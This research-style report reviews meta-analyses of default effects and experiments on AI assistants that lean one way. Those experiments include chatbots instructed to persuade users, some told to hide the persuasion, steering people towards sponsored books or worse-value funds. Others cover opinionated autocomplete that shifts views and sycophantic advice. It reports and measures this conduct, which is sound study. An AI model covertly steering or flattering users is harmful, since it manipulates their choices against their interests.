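Jachimowicz and colleagues compared studies by domain, country, decade, sample size and several other characteristics. Only the domain made a noticeable difference. Effects were 0.73 larger in consumer decisions and 0.47 smaller in environmental ones, though the environmental difference fell just short of significance. They suggest that effects may be larger in consumer decisions because people hold consumer preferences less firmly. They found no reliable difference between field experiments and hypothetical choices, but 58 datasets are too few to rule one out.

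Two trained coders also rated how much each design was likely to work through endorsement, ease and endowment. Each additional point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d, and the presence of endowment with an increase of 0.31. Ease made no difference (−0.05). In this analysis, the environmental difference grew to 0.60 and became significant. I² was still 92 percent, so most of the differences between studies remained unexplained.

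These ratings are rough because the coders judged descriptions of experiments, had no measure of what participants thought, and agreed only moderately on endorsement and ease. The result for endowment was not statistically significant when the uncertainty was calculated a different way. Researchers also chose their own designs, so studies that scored high on endorsement may have differed in other ways.

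The result for ease is the least informative, because the experiments rarely varied how hard it was to leave the default, while real institutions vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. The one experiment described earlier that varied effort made people solve puzzles before they could change a preselected donation, and it found a large difference.

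### How researchers correct for publication bias

A researcher who finds that a default made no difference may never write it up, or a journal may reject the paper. This publication bias would make the published average too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for it with a method called trim and fill, which assumes that results should scatter evenly around the average and adds imaginary studies where one side looks too empty. It added eight studies, all with large effects, which raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. Publication bias also usually leads to larger reported effects in smaller studies, but a separate test did not find that pattern. Both tests are unreliable when true effects vary this much, and Jachimowicz and colleagues ask readers to interpret the results with caution.

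The evidence for publication bias looks much stronger when researchers pool all kinds of nudges. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, divided nudges into three groups. Information nudges change how people learn about the options, structure nudges (which include defaults) change how the options are arranged, and assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people follow through. The average effect size was 0.45 across all nudges, or 0.43 after a data correction, and 0.62 for defaults alone. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged a moderate publication bias but did not adjust their main result for it.

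Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method called robust Bayesian meta-analysis. It works in four steps:

1. Write down many models of how the published results could have arisen. Some set the average effect at exactly zero, and others let it differ from zero. Some assume a single true effect, and others let it vary between studies. Some include publication bias, and others do not.
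2. Estimate the bias in the models that include it. Selection models estimate how much less often journals carry certain results, such as nonsignificant ones, and count those that did appear more heavily. If journals carried only one in four, each would count as four. Other models draw a line through the relation between a study's effect and its standard error, which is larger in small studies, and extend the line to a standard error of zero.
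3. Check how well each model predicts the data, and give better models more weight.
4. Average the estimates of all the models, using these weights.

For example, if studies with a standard error of 0.3 report an average d of 0.7 and studies with a standard error of 0.1 report 0.3, the line through these points has a slope of 2. The corrected effect is the line's value at a standard error of zero, which is 0.1. In the nudge data the slope was 2.10, which Maier and colleagues call severe.

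The correction lowered the average effect of all nudges from 0.43 to 0.04 (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.14). The average fell to 0.00 for information nudges, to 0.01 for assistance nudges, and from 0.58 to 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) for structure nudges. The data on structure nudges were 1.12 times as likely if their average effect was zero as if it was not, which is almost no evidence either way, and Maier and colleagues call the result undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected average was 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) for structure nudges and 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) for all nudges. In both cases the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

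The figure of 0.12 is a weighted average of models that assume no average effect and models that allow one. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 1.12 puts 53 percent of the weight on the models that assume no effect, so the others must average about 0.25 to give 0.12 overall. Anyone who rules out a zero average effect for structure nudges should therefore read the result as roughly 0.25, which is still less than half of the published 0.58.

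### Whether the correction applies to defaults

The estimated average effect depends partly on which bias-correction models researchers include. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, applied the same method to 144 estimates from field studies. The average effect fell from 0.09 to zero, and the data were 63.5 times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one. When they removed the models that fit a line relating effect size to standard error, the estimate was 0.06 and the evidence was again inconclusive. Small studies can report larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as testing more intensive programmes, and a fitted line cannot separate these reasons from bias. Correction roughly halved the average effect of the 11 nudges in the dataset, from 0.35 to 0.17.

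*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections to the data from Mertens and colleagues and obtained averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. The 0.08 came from trim and fill, which raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80. By this test, the default studies lack the pattern that lowers the average for nudges in general. That is a reason to doubt that default effects would shrink as much as those of other nudges, though not a strong one, since the test is unreliable in both cases. Szaszi and colleagues mention defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they cite the 2019 meta-analysis for this, so their view isn't independent support.

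Neither reanalysis estimated a corrected average for defaults alone, and the default category in the nudge data is mixed. Its most extreme study compared how much pasta cafeteria customers ate on days with normal portions and days with portions 50 percent larger. The dataset, available on R-universe, classifies this as a default with a d of 3.08. Larger portions change what people get if they do nothing, but this differs from a choice between opting in and opting out. The 0.62 figure for defaults therefore covers more than the comparison that Jachimowicz and colleagues made.

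### Whether the average means anything

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) use the pasta study as a central example in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their research-methods blog. The study's author told them that it had involved no nudging at all. They argue that the average effect of nudging is meaningless, with or without a correction. They compare it to averaging the heights of three buildings that are two storeys, two metres and two people tall, which gives an average of two but no unit. They also point out that the corrected estimate for financial nudges was zero, with no variation between studies, which would mean that no financial default has any effect. The pension records and the randomised experiment in Afghanistan make that very hard to believe.

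They add that publication bias can also work in the other direction, because researchers who already expect defaults to have large effects may not bother to run or publish another study that confirms it. Jachimowicz and colleagues offer the same explanation for why large effects seemed to be missing from their data. It is plausible, but neither team could count unpublished studies.

In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges work, and say that with hindsight they would have written "no overall evidence" in their title. They estimate that 21.5 percent of nudge effects are larger than 0.3 even after the correction. They defend averages as a check on surprising results from small studies. One study of bedtime reminders reported a d of 1.18 among 20 white teenagers, but combining that result with the average for similar nudges reduces the estimate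 to 0.07. By the same reasoning, the estimate from a small default experiment should move towards the average for defaults.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions whether true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, as the models behind the corrected averages assume. If the curve is centred near zero, almost as many nudges must backfire as work. Since 91 percent of the published effects are positive, the models imply that most of the negative ones went unpublished. But the same published results could arise without much bias if few nudges backfire, many do very little and some do a lot. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, favour the explanation that negative effects went unpublished, because in most domains the published effects stop abruptly around zero.

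In the post, the corrected average among effects in the intended direction is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These figures must be positive because they exclude nudges that backfired, so they don't show that a new nudge will work. The criticism of the bell curve is more useful for defaults. A symmetric curve around zero would mean that preselecting an option puts people off about as often as it attracts them, but only 2 of the 58 default datasets show a significant negative effect.

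### Averages of meta-analyses

An abstract by Kaiser and others in New Economics Papers (2025) reports a pooled analysis of 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts (interventions that teach people skills). The average effect was 0.173, but it fell to 0.063 after adjustment for publication bias, with an interval of 0.044 to 0.08. Considerable variation remained.

A second synthesis combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering about 1,600 studies. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotion Beyond Bias* that the average effect was 0.27. It was 0.29 when the researchers averaged over several models of publication bias, but 0.004 when they corrected for small studies reporting larger effects. Structure nudges had the largest average effect, at 0.40, but the difference from other nudges was not reliable. Stehlík (2025) notes in *Signal vs. Noise* that most of the 14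 meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality, and pooling them does not correct their faults.

The table compares the averages before and after correction.

| What researchers pooled | Published average | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, opt-out against opt-in (58 datasets) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.11, depending on the method |
| Structure nudges, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12, or 0.23 with one estimate per study |
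| 14 meta-analyses of nudges | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004 |
| 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Only the top row is about defaults alone, and its correction is the crudest. The lower rows include many interventions that work differently, such as messages about what other people do. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of such messages in health, and correcting them with the method that Maier and colleagues used left no effect. People still have to act on a message, whereas a default applies even to people who never read it.

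The well-known averages in DellaVigna and Linos (2022) do not cover defaults. The study found that nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 in trials by two government nudge units, but it left out interventions that changed what happens to people who do nothing. This rule excluded only two nudges from the government trials, so those units had hardly tested defaults. The drop from 8.7 to 1.4 is a reason for caution about reminders and redesigned letters, but it does not show how much default effects shrink outside academic research.

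Evidence from medicine is thinner. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about the aims of their care. Defaults and priming, grouped together, multiplied the odds of such a conversation by 3.28 (2.06 to 5.22). If 20 percent of patients would otherwise have had one, that would raise the share to about 45 percent. Some of the studies had no control group, and the randomised trials of all types of nudge together gave a smaller odds ratio of 2.20. The nudges changed what clinicians did, so the result does not show how far a default would influence a patient's own choice of treatment.

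### The range to expect in a new setting

The confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes the average effect across the default studies. Predicting the effect of a new default in one particular setting requires a prediction interval, which includes both the uncertainty about the average and the real differences between settings.

Jachimowicz and colleagues do not report a prediction interval, but their figures allow a rough one. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.30/3.92, or about 0.077. If the 58 datasets count about equally, the standard deviation of their results is 0.077 × √58, or about 0.58, and almost none of this is due to chance. The interval for a new setting is then

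0.68 ± 2.0 × √(0.58² + 0.077²) = 0.68 ± 1.17

which runs from −0.49 to 1.85. For a yes-or-no choice with shares centred on 50 percent, the same interval runs from a 24-point loss to an 80-point gain.

On these figures, about one new default in five would have an effect below 0.2, the usual mark for a small effect, and about two in five would exceed 0.8, the mark for a large one. Roughly one in eight would backfire, though this figure is probably too high, because it relies on a symmetric bell curve and backfiring was rare among the 58 datasets. The lower end of the interval may be closer to zero.

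More research of the same kind would not narrow the prediction interval much. With ten times as many datasets, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.63 to 0.73, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.45 to 1.8. Narrowing it would require knowing which features of a setting make a default strong or weak, and the features that Jachimowicz and colleagues tested explained little of the variation.

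The effects of nudges in general also vary widely. Mertens and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.48 to 1.39 and expected about 15 percent of nudges to backfire. Maier and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.32 in true effects around the corrected average of 0.04, which implies a range of about −0.59 to 0.67. Even if the most pessimistic correction applied to defaults, a particular default could still have an effect close to the published average.

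Even this range holds only if the new setting resembles those already studied, and the 58 datasets compared opt-in with opt-out defaults, not different sets of value weights. A company could learn more about how far its job-comparison tool steers people by running a modest experiment. If it assigned 200 users to each of two defaults, and about half of each group chose the option being measured, it could estimate the difference between the groups to within about 10 percentage points either way. That is far narrower than the range from the published studies.

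## Experiments in which an AI system leaned one way

Several research teams have run experiments roughly like this with AI systems, using books, investments and political opinions instead of job offers. They gave people an AI system that favoured one side and measured what those people then chose or believed.

In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people. An assistant that weighs pay and family time equally by default has not been told to sell job A, and it would recommend job B if the scores were different. It has an unprompted leaning, a tendency in its ordinary answers that appears without any instruction to favour a side. Instructed persuasion probably moves people more within a single conversation, so its effects are closer to an upper limit on the influence of default weights than to an estimate of it.

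### Assistants with instructions to sell

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of instructed persuasion. The researchers had 528 British adults chat for ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and then say which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. They instructed the assistant to highlight the strengths of one novel and play down its weaknesses, without lying, and varied which novel it favoured.

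The share choosing a given novel differed by 36 percentage points between the two versions. The default studies measured the gap between two opposite defaults in the same way, and it averaged 27 points for yes-or-no choices. Werner and colleagues say that 36 percent of consumers would switch if the steering were reversed, which is true only if nobody reacted against the assistant.

The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, so, like the studies that compared only opt-in with opt-out, it lacks a baseline. Werner and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because a neutral result would always fall between the two groups' results, but it would not necessarily fall halfway. The purchase was also hypothetical, and the researchers picked two similar books so that few people would have a strong preference.

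When asked afterwards, 38.8 percent of participants did not think the assistant had tried to influence them, even though the instructions had explained that it acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Fewer might have noticed the influence if they had not been asked about it directly and paid for correct answers. Those who noticed still leaned towards the book that the assistant promoted.

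In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book to receive after the study, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading language models. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. This gave a clearer baseline, because about 20 percent of people would pick a sponsored book if nothing favoured those books.

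The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. When a participant identified books as promoted, the detection score is the share of those books that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system favoured sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
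| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first in the chat raised their share of choices about 7 points above the 20 percent baseline, and the difference from the search page was not significant. Active persuasion raised it about 41 points. The model's comments on the books therefore mattered far more than their order. An assistant's weights can affect both, since an assistant that favours pay may list job A first and also give reasons for taking it. The results suggest that the reasons would have more influence, although the larger effect came from active persuasion, which an assistant with default weights does not attempt.

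Salvi and colleagues also measured how much participants valued the book they had chosen by offering to swap it for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. They conclude that people who had been steered valued their choice as much as the others did. But most people preferred a dollar to the book, so they may have had little reason to resist the chatbot. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

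A choice between novels has no right answer, so these results can't show whether the steering left anyone worse off. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice that does have one. Participants decided how much to put into an index fund in each period and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Each provider charged a fixed commission β on every purchase and a share α of the final value. Someone who invests x per period ends up with

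(x − β)(1 − α) × growth

and the growth is the same for both providers. Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and 4 percent at the end, while provider B charges 4 per purchase and 1 percent at the end. A is better for anyone who invests less than 100 per period, and B is better for anyone who invests more. As in the two-job example, the best option changes at a threshold. But here the threshold applies to the amount invested and has nothing to do with the investor's values, so choosing the wrong provider is simply a mistake.

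A random draw decided which provider the chatbot promoted. The share of people choosing the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher than in the no-advice group when the chatbot promoted that provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one, a gap of about 53 points. Human advisers with no financial training, who earned a commission if the investor followed their advice, influenced people less. A chatbot that participants believed their bank had provided shifted choices by 9.9 points more than these advisers did when promoting the better provider and by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one.

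The fund choice may have produced a larger effect than the novels because the fees were hard to compare and the investors had little else to base a decision on. A person with two job offers knows things about her own life that the assistant doesn't, which should make her harder to influence. A patient comparing two unfamiliar treatments may be more like the investors.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

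Other experiments measured beliefs rather than purchases. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

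Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them by pressing a key. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but received no suggestions.

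People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so new information can't explain the whole shift. Views also shifted among the people who saw suggestions but accepted none of them, about 30 percent of that group.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with the suggestions moved from their earlier views towards the model's position, while those who wrote without them did not. Because the comparison groups had no assistant, these experiments don't show how an assistant that leans one way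 compares with a balanced one. They also measured views only shortly after the writing task, so the shift may fade.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, suggests how an AI's leaning could influence them. Its participants shifted from recalling their own ideas to judging and extending the AI's. This resembles query theory, in which early thoughts crowd out later ones, except that the AI supplies the early thoughts. The writing experiments covered political opinions, where many people already have a view, so they may understate the effect on tradeoffs where people's views are less settled, such as pay against family time.

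### Noticing the lean, and warnings about it

Most people in the autocomplete experiments did not think the suggestions had affected them. About three-quarters described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, only 22.3 percent of people in the main persuasion group reported any bias. Those who did usually identified the promoted books correctly, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias.

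People also misjudge how much different systems influence them. In experiments reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with accurate and biased algorithms and then rated how much each had affected their responses. The biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A user who says that an assistant's advice hasn't changed her priorities may therefore be wrong, so companies can't rely on such reports to find out whether their default weights matter.

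News that a keyboard seller was short of money made a default effect disappear in the experiment described earlier. Warnings about AI systems have usually achieved less:

- Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". The share choosing them fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, which was not a significant difference.
- Greubel and colleagues disclosed that a bank would profit if investors followed its chatbot. The chatbot had about as much influence as one with no stated interest.
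- In the second autocomplete experiment, neither a warning before writing nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in people's views.

Dolan reports that the autocomplete warning told people about the tool's bias, whereas Science News compares it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. If the warning was general, people may not have known which suggestions to distrust.

A sharper warning had a clearer effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one misconception with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their mind while remaining truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale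 from 0 to 4.

Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, so the warning removed 28 percent of the change (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). People who received it wrote more and argued more with the model. A milder version without the picture removed 23 percent. Both partisan warnings reduced the change more than a general notice that AI companies try to correct bias in their models.

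The researchers selected people who held the misconception, and all of them talked to the model. Some may have drifted back from an unusually strong first answer without any persuasion. If so, the warning removed more than 28 percent of the real effect.

The result is compatible with Salvi and colleagues' finding that labels made no significant difference. Given their standard errors, the labels could have had any effect from raising the share by 1 point to lowering it by about 12.5. Removing 28 percent of the 41 points above the baseline would lower the share by 11.5 points, which is within that range. A warning that gives people a reason to distrust the adviser might therefore remove a quarter of its influence in both settings, but most would remain.

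None of these warnings told people how the system weighed one good against another, so the experiments don't show whether disclosing an assistant's weights would change decisions more or less than giving people a reason to distrust it.

### Assistants without instructions to lean

The closest evidence on default weights comes from ordinary assistants that nobody instructed to favour anything. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, tested two such assistants with real purchases. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. Participants were randomly assigned to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

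People who used an assistant spent more than those who used search. In a ProMarket article, Zac and Gal give a figure only for the version of ChatGPT that was instructed to steer people. Its users spent over one euro more on average. Zac and Gal describe this as the largest effect, so the unmodified assistants must have raised spending by less. With about 66 people in each group, the estimates for each assistant are probably imprecise.

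Participants spent more but did not get clothes with better Amazon ratings, although ratings are a crude measure of quality. They did not notice any manipulation. They said they trusted the assistants less than search users trusted search, and found the task harder, but they still spent more. A separate language model detected the manipulative wording in the conversations with moderate accuracy, so software may be better than shoppers at detecting when an assistant favors one side.

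Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending partly to the products that people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the assistants favoured established brands, which often cost more. The unmodified assistants behaved as though brand counted for more, and price for less, than in Amazon's ranking. Amazon's ranking isn't neutral either, because sorting by sales gives weight to what other people buy. The experiment therefore compared two sets of default weights, but because people also shopped in different ways, it can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of chatting with an assistant.

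The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, studied a wider range of decisions, using an assistant that had not been told to lean one way. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, a second could consult an assistant based on Gemini, a third had to send it at least one message before answering each question, and a fourth had to consult a version that asked questions instead of giving answers.

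In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a library was offering a better room for free. Some had already paid a small deposit and others the full, non-refundable fee. In another, they chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone at the higher price. The trial also included the trolley problem, in which participants judged whether it was acceptable to save five people by diverting a train onto one person, or by pushing a man in front of it.

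The table compares people without AI with people who had to consult the assistant. The shares are approximate because they come from BIT's regression estimates.

| Decision | No AI | Had to consult the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the hotel room after paying a small deposit | 23% | 16% |
| Kept the hotel room after paying in full | 52% | 32% |
| Chose the cheap subscription, no decoy | 78% | 85% |
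| Chose the cheap subscription, decoy present | 68% | 55% |
| Approved of diverting the train | 85% | 88% |
| Approved of pushing the man | 14% | 21% |

The hotel result shows that ordinary advice can change many people's choices. The assistant recommended the library no matter how much people had already paid for the hotel, and the share who stayed with the hotel after paying in full fell by 20 percentage points. This advice was good, since the money was gone either way. The assistant also made people less likely to abandon a reliable taxi route after one unlucky trip.

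The subscription choice is more relevant to value weights because it depends on how much a person values the print edition relative to its price. The assistant moved people towards the cheap option when there was no decoy and towards the expensive one when there was. The decoy was no use to anybody, so it should not have changed the tradeoff. In BIT's own tests, the model sometimes warned that the decoy pushed people towards the full package and then recommended the full package anyway. A useless option can therefore reverse an assistant's implied weights, and users may follow the assistant in either direction.

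The assistant had no significant effect on moral judgments, but the version that only asked questions did. With that version, the gap between approval of diverting the train and approval of pushing the man shrank by 14 points, mostly because more people accepted the push. BIT suggests that reflection made people notice the similarity between the two cases. An assistant that refuses to give an answer can therefore still influence the one a person reaches, because it chooses what to ask. For example, asking "What would a typical evening look like in each job?" would draw attention to family time.

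Uneven dropout seriously weakens the trial. About 94 percent of people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70 percent of those who had to consult the assistant and 65 percent of those who had to use the version that asked questions. The people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that several results could shrink substantially or reverse in the worst case. The scenarios were also hypothetical. When BIT removed the assistant and asked about a cinema ticket and a gym membership, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the earlier advice had not taught people a lasting habit.

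Assistants can also lean towards whatever the user already thinks, which is called sycophancy. Stanford (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which people sought advice about personal conflicts. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the experiments had more than 2,400 participants, and in one of them people read replies from either an agreeable model or one told to be critical but polite. Agreeable replies made people surer that they were right and less empathetic, but people still preferred them.

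In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a model's advice moved users away from their initial leanings on average, even though the model flattered them and offered more reasons for the side they already favoured. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted otherwise. Perhaps even agreeable advice mentions considerations the user had not thought of. The *Science* study compared agreeable with critical advice, which may be why it points the other way. Default weights would matter less if an assistant mostly returned the user's own priorities to her. But if Conlon and Schwardmann's finding applies to choosing a job, a user who leans strongly towards family time could be told she is right and still end up giving more weight to pay.

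### The experiment that is still missing

None of the experiments found for this report randomised an assistant's default weights over personal goods, such as pay and family time, and then recorded what people decided. The nearest, *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), measured participants' preferences and then had them make choices with help from personalised recommendation algorithms. When the algorithm pursued only the user's interests, people chose options with a higher expected value. Schleef is concerned with platforms that bias recommendations, so the main question is whose interests the algorithm serves. Default weights can mislead even when the assistant serves only the user, because it may not know how she ranks her goals.

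Researchers could adapt the slider test suggested earlier to an assistant. They would recruit people with a real decision to make, measure each person's own weights some time beforehand, and include a group that gets no recommendation, the baseline that Werner and colleagues left out. Ideally they would also ask people about their choice a year later.

Such a trial would need many more people than a test of a pre-ticked box. Suppose the two weights lead to different recommendations for 30 percent of participants, and the recommendation changes the choice of 20 percent of those people. The gap across all participants is then 6 percentage points. A trial with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that gap would need about 1,100 people per group, compared with about 100 for a 20-point gap. Researchers could recruit fewer people by including only those whose offers lie on either side of the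 threshold, but they would first have to find out what the offers were.

Researchers may also hesitate to influence people's careers at random. Companies can compare versions of an assistant on their own users, but outsiders have little insight into how providers choose settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are, according to *Playing with the dials of belief*. In a related experiment, researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy, with a focus on AI as an adviser in economically important decisions. The experiment varies how readily the assistant agrees with the user, not how it weighs her pay against her time.

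## The leanings of deployed assistants and how often users change settings

Default weights matter in practice only if deployed assistants lean in consistent directions and users leave those leanings in place. Researchers have audited the leanings of several popular models, but there is less evidence on whether users change them. Most of it comes from figures OpenAI has released on which ChatGPT models people use, which are only a rough guide to whether people would change an assistant's weights.

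### Everyday tasks that involve a tradeoff

Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave six language models 30 small tasks whose instructions left something open, such as which flight to book. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In August and September 2024 each model did every task 100 times, and in September 100 American crowdworkers each did the same tasks once. The table shows five of the tasks.

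| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bought fruit at a farmers' market for $50, not at a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%, the others 5% at most |
| Paid $15.00, not $12.50, for a battery from a shop that does not sell customer data | 70% | All six 100% |
| Took the greenest of four flights, at a higher price | 28% | Llama 3.1 and Claude about 50%, the others 0% to 17% |
| Average restaurant tip | 19.1% | 9.0% to 18.9% |
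| Advised a Spanish speaker to learn English next | 56% | All six 0% |

On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. This count exaggerates the difference, because a model often gives the same answer every time while people disagree with each other. Even a model that always gives the most common human answer counts as different. All six models paid extra for the battery, as did 70 percent of people, so the models' choice would suit that share of users if people's choices reflect what they want. On the fruit basket, five of the models chose differently from about three-quarters of people.

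The five models that almost never paid 11 percent more for the farmers' market always paid 20 percent more for privacy, so their leanings were not a general preference for cheaper options. In the task closest to a choice between pay and family time, people and models ranked eight emails. People never gave high priority to the personal ones, but the models ranked an invitation to catch up over coffee highly in 15 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. An assistant may therefore lean towards private life in one task and towards money in another, so a user can't predict from one audit result how it will weigh two job offers.

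At least some of the models also differed significantly from each other on 27 tasks, and on 7 tasks every model differed from every other. On most of these tradeoffs, a user who knew how each assistant leaned could get different weights by switching. Switching would not let her avoid the leanings on privacy or on the next language to learn, which all six shared. Weights can also change without the user switching, because versions from the same developer differed too. For example, GPT-3.5 tipped 9.0 percent on average and GPT-4o tipped 13.1 percent.

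In April 2025 Arunasalam and colleagues checked some of the tasks again. Rewording a request usually changed little. Listing the options in a different order substantially changed all six models' choices, although no order brought them close to the human answers. A user who mentions job B before job A may therefore get different advice from one who mentions job A first. Telling the models that the diner was in Japan, where tipping is rude, lowered the tip only slightly, which suggests that background information alone may not override a default weight.

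Both the people and the models made simulated choices. Crowdworkers who guessed that a task was about ethics may have picked the greener or more local option more readily than they would with their own money, which would make the models look less inclined to pay extra for such options by comparison.

### Recommendations that models share

A second audit asked open questions, the way people usually ask for recommendations. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,070 questions on ten topics with help from GPT-4o. The questions represented nine types of user, such as people concerned with budget, sustainability or convenience. In March 2025 the team put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in a fresh chat, and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer.

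The table shows which name each model recommended most often on each topic, and the share of the 207 answers on that topic that included it in the top five.

| Topic | Gemini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 91% | Tesla, 92% | Tesla, 89% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64% | Marriott, 77% | Marriott, 43% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 91% | Samsung, 97% | Samsung, 100% |
| Universities | Stanford, 85% | Stanford, 64% | Stanford, 48% |
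| Travel destinations | US, 33% | US, 49% | US, 32% |
| Running shoes | Brooks, 70% | Nike, 86% | Nike, 73% |
| Laptops | Lenovo, 70% | Dell, 85% | Dell, 82% |
| Telecommunications | Verizon, 88% | T-Mobile, 93% | Verizon, 86% |
| Wine regions (country) | France, 90% | US, 86% | France, 100% |
| Weekend cities | Asheville, 31% | Portland, 28% | Paris, 51% |

All three models had the same favourite in five topics, and at least two agreed in nine. A user who switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek for a different view of electric cars would still find Tesla in about nine answers out of ten. The rankings also hardly changed when the team repeated the laptop questions five times.

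The models from American developers also favoured American names. All three models named American universities roughly 9 to 13 times as often as European ones, although the QS World University Rankings for 2025 put four American and five European universities in the top ten. For weekend trips, all ten of Gemini's most frequent suggestions and nine of GPT-4o's were American cities, while DeepSeek leaned towards Europe. The team asked from Sweden but in English, which may have suggested an American user.

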